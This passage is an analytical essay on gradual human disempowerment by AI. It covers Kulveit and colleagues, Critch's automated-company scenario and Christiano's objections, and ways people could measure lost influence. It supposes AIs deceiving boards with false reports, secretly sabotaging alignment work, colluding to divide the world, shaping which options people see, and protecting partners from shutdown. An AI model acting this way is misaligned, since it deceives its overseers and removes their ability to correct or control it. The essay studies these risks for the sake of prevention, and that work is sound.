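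A tax on AI could also make the problem worse. If a government gets its money from AI companies and hands some of it to citizens, the citizens depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to repair another can simply move the weakness elsewhere.

They also expect losses of influence in one area to cause further losses in others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against limits on automation and on advertising to make automation popular. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence in each of three areas: the economy, culture and government. Each year, they lose 2 points in each area, plus a tenth of the points they have already lost in each of the other two. After ten years, they have lost about 52 points in each area, compared with 20 if the areas didn't affect one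 another. They lose everything within 14 years instead of 50.

### Would people push back?

The calculation leaves out the possibility that people will resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh for the same omission. In both, feedback only makes matters worse, and society moves toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it, possibly well before AI is powerful enough to cause the damage they fear. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, the expectation of powerful AI could by itself cause social upheaval.

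Adding some resistance to the example changes the result greatly. If people win back a quarter of their accumulated losses each year, their influence levels off at 60 points. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how strong resistance is, which neither side has measured, and on whether it weakens as people lose influence. People resist by striking, voting and protesting, and Kulveit and colleagues expect these methods to stop working. If that happens, early resistance would be worth much more than late resistance.

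*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues, is more optimistic about waiting. It argues that a problem that develops slowly gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI, whereas a takeover may leave them no time. But that help is only useful if the AI is reasonably honest.

### Who would get the money?

The same reply gives reasons to doubt that people would lose their economic power at all. If AI systems do all the work but don't earn wages, the income goes to the people who own them. If AI systems do earn wages, companies can keep making more systems, which pushes wages down to little more than the cost of running a system. Governments could also tax those wages heavily.

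This argument applies much more strongly to owners than to everyone else. According to the reply, most people could lose their influence to a small number of business leaders, officials and investors, but those few probably would not lose theirs. The people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The reply's rough guess is that everyone losing influence despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

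Owning assets may be less secure than this suggests. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Someone who owned a share of every company today might own little of the economy in 20 years if most of its value were then in companies that don't exist today. The owner would also need governments to keep respecting property rights when they had less reason to do so.

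*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) argues that another proposal, giving everyone a loyal AI to represent their interests, would not be enough because companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. A person who sues a big company today faces other humans and can sometimes outwit them, but in the future that person's cheap AI might face one with far more computing power. A company's AIs could also share a single strategy, while millions of personal AIs would each pursue different goals. Personal AIs might still help, but people would also need a government designed to preserve their power.

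### Critch's automated companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells a story in which people lose influence to companies rather than to any one AI. The story begins with software that helps managers run companies. The software soon replaces most of the managers, sometimes including the chief executive, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

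The automated companies can make deals much faster with one another than with companies that people run. Before long, a network of them can produce everything it needs, including materials, buildings, power and robots. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with no useful records to audit. Meanwhile, people enjoy plenty of cheap goods and can't show a court that the companies are harming anyone. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just placating them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the network too much to shut it down. The network eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

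Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate and keep up, but countries with loose rules attract companies and boom. Stricter countries then have to relax their rules or fall behind. Each version ends the same way because the same competition drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or shutting down a single AI might likewise change little.

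Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that competition explains why the companies produce so much but not why their owners never benefit. A company run by a loyal AI would also automate, trade with the network and grow as fast as it could, but it would then use its wealth as its shareholders wished. If the company were heading for disaster, a loyal AI executive would explain this to the board. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, since they know they could do much better for their owners and don't care.

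Critch replied that the boards would cause the problem themselves. In his account, each AI executive at first meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer, even if the AI warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but would put its own company at a disadvantage by stopping alone. Christiano considers it a standard case of misalignment when an AI keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while moving further from what they really want.

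Christiano and Critch disagree partly about what to call misaligned, and partly about how much of a disadvantage a company faces if it stays loyal to its owners. Suppose automated companies grow by 20% a year, and regular meetings reduce one company's growth to 19%. After 20 years, that company is still 85% as large as its rivals, and its owners have plenty of influence. If the meetings reduce its growth to 10%, it ends up only 18% as large. Christiano thinks the disadvantage from preserving human values is very small. Critch agrees about the long run, but thinks companies with no such values could gain a decisive lead early on.

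Governments might also step in. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the major powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers honestly warned them of that risk, a handful of governments could force everyone to slow down. Critch still put the chance of two or more cultures racing each other to extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI at about 3% at most. These were personal estimates from 2021, and no data on automated economies existed to test them.

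### What misalignment adds

The owners in Critch's story could lose out if their AIs were misaligned. A company's AI could keep reporting record profits and telling the board that everything was fine while reinvesting those profits in projects that serve only AIs' goals. If the board became suspicious and asked a second misaligned AI to investigate, that AI might give the same answer.

People could lose influence even if the AIs aren't plotting. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world with about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger. People start to think AIs should sometimes be free to pursue their own interests, even ones that seem worthless. A few cautious people use more truthful AIs and avoid the riskiest businesses, but they gradually fall behind everyone else.

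This version of drift requires AIs that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. One reply is that this situation probably wouldn't last, because people would have millions of AIs working on alignment. If those AIs were honest enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they secretly sabotaged the work, they would be seeking power after all, and drift might be the early stage of a more deliberate attempt to gain it.

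### Drift and division compared

Drift and an agreed division would respond differently to attempts to stop them.

| | Drift | Agreed division |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Competition that rewards handing decisions to AI, and people who can't agree to stop | Misaligned AIs that can reach a deal, check it and enforce it |
| What people would see | Many small changes, each with an ordinary business or political reason | A sudden loss of control, or the same small changes if the AIs hide the deal |
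| If people shut down one AI | A competitor takes over its work | Its partners may protect it, or the deal may fall apart |
| If people try to reverse a decision | The change is slow and expensive, but AIs carry it out | AIs from different developers delay it or argue against it |
| What might prevent it | Agreements between companies or countries to keep people in charge | Limits on contact between AIs, and rewards for informers |

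A coalition of AIs might not need to turn openly against people. While people were handing over more control every year, an attack would be risky and gain the coalition little. Its members could instead give advice that favored handing over more. One might recommend automating the power grid, another might report that human checks were slowing down the ports, and a third might reassure a worried minister. Everything they said could be true. People would still sign the orders, but the AIs would decide which options people saw. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI could deliberately leave people with authority that no longer has any effect.

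Waiting would improve the coalition's chance of winning any later fight (p in the joining rule). It would also require less trust between the AIs. In a surprise attack, each AI has to rely on its partners at one decisive moment. A slow transfer of control gives each AI many chances to check whether the others are keeping to the deal while the stakes are still small. Once the AIs controlled most factories and data centers, they could divide these assets among themselves without force.

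The strategy has its own risks. Developers might replace a member of the coalition with a newer model that never agreed to the deal. A longer plot would also give each member more opportunities to inform on the others. And if the members' advice always leaned the same way, people could detect the pattern by asking an AI outside the coalition the same questions.

### What people could watch

A good test of influence is whether people can still reverse a decision. Suppose that last year a city could have returned its water system to human operators within a day, but now it would need six months to train enough operators. People have lost influence over the water system, even if nobody wants to switch back. Governments could run regular drills to find out how long such reversals take, what they cost and whether the AI systems cooperate.

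Ownership is another sign of how much influence people have. If people own the factories, data centers and land, they may keep their influence even when AI does all the work. But an owner who can't sell an asset, change its purpose or understand what it is doing has much less influence than ownership suggests. Anyone tracking ownership would also have to check what owners can do with their assets. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision.

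Trade among AIs that never benefits people would be a direct sign of the kind of economy Critch describes. Counting sales in which both the buyer and the seller are AIs would not be enough to measure it, because one AI might sell steel to another that uses it to build homes for people. Investigators would have to trace the steel to its final use and work out how much never benefits a person. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which stock indices stop reflecting human prosperity as industries in which robots serve robots come to dominate them.

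These signs would show that people were losing influence, but not why. It would be more likely that AIs had agreed to divide the world if competing AIs left one another's markets alone when they could profit by entering them, or if AIs from different developers gave the same false reassurances. Resistance that spread from one company's AIs to another's after an attempted shutdown would be even more suspicious. Even this evidence could mislead, because AIs may behave in similar ways without any agreement. The AI sellers in Lin and colleagues' experiment divided a market without exchanging a message, and models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Records of a secret deal, or testimony from an AI that had taken part in one, would be much stronger evidence.

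Existing statistics cover only a small part of this. American workers' share of output fell to a record low last spring, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The figure covers businesses outside farming, and the series goes back to 1947 (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026). A broader measure is workers' pay and benefits as a share of national income. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), that share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

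Kulveit and colleagues would expect labor's share of income to fall as AI replaced workers. But it can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher profits at companies with few competitors, and the rest of the income still goes mostly to human owners. Nor can we use the labor share to detect a coalition, because it would fall in the same way whether AI systems were competing for people's work or had secretly agreed to divide it.
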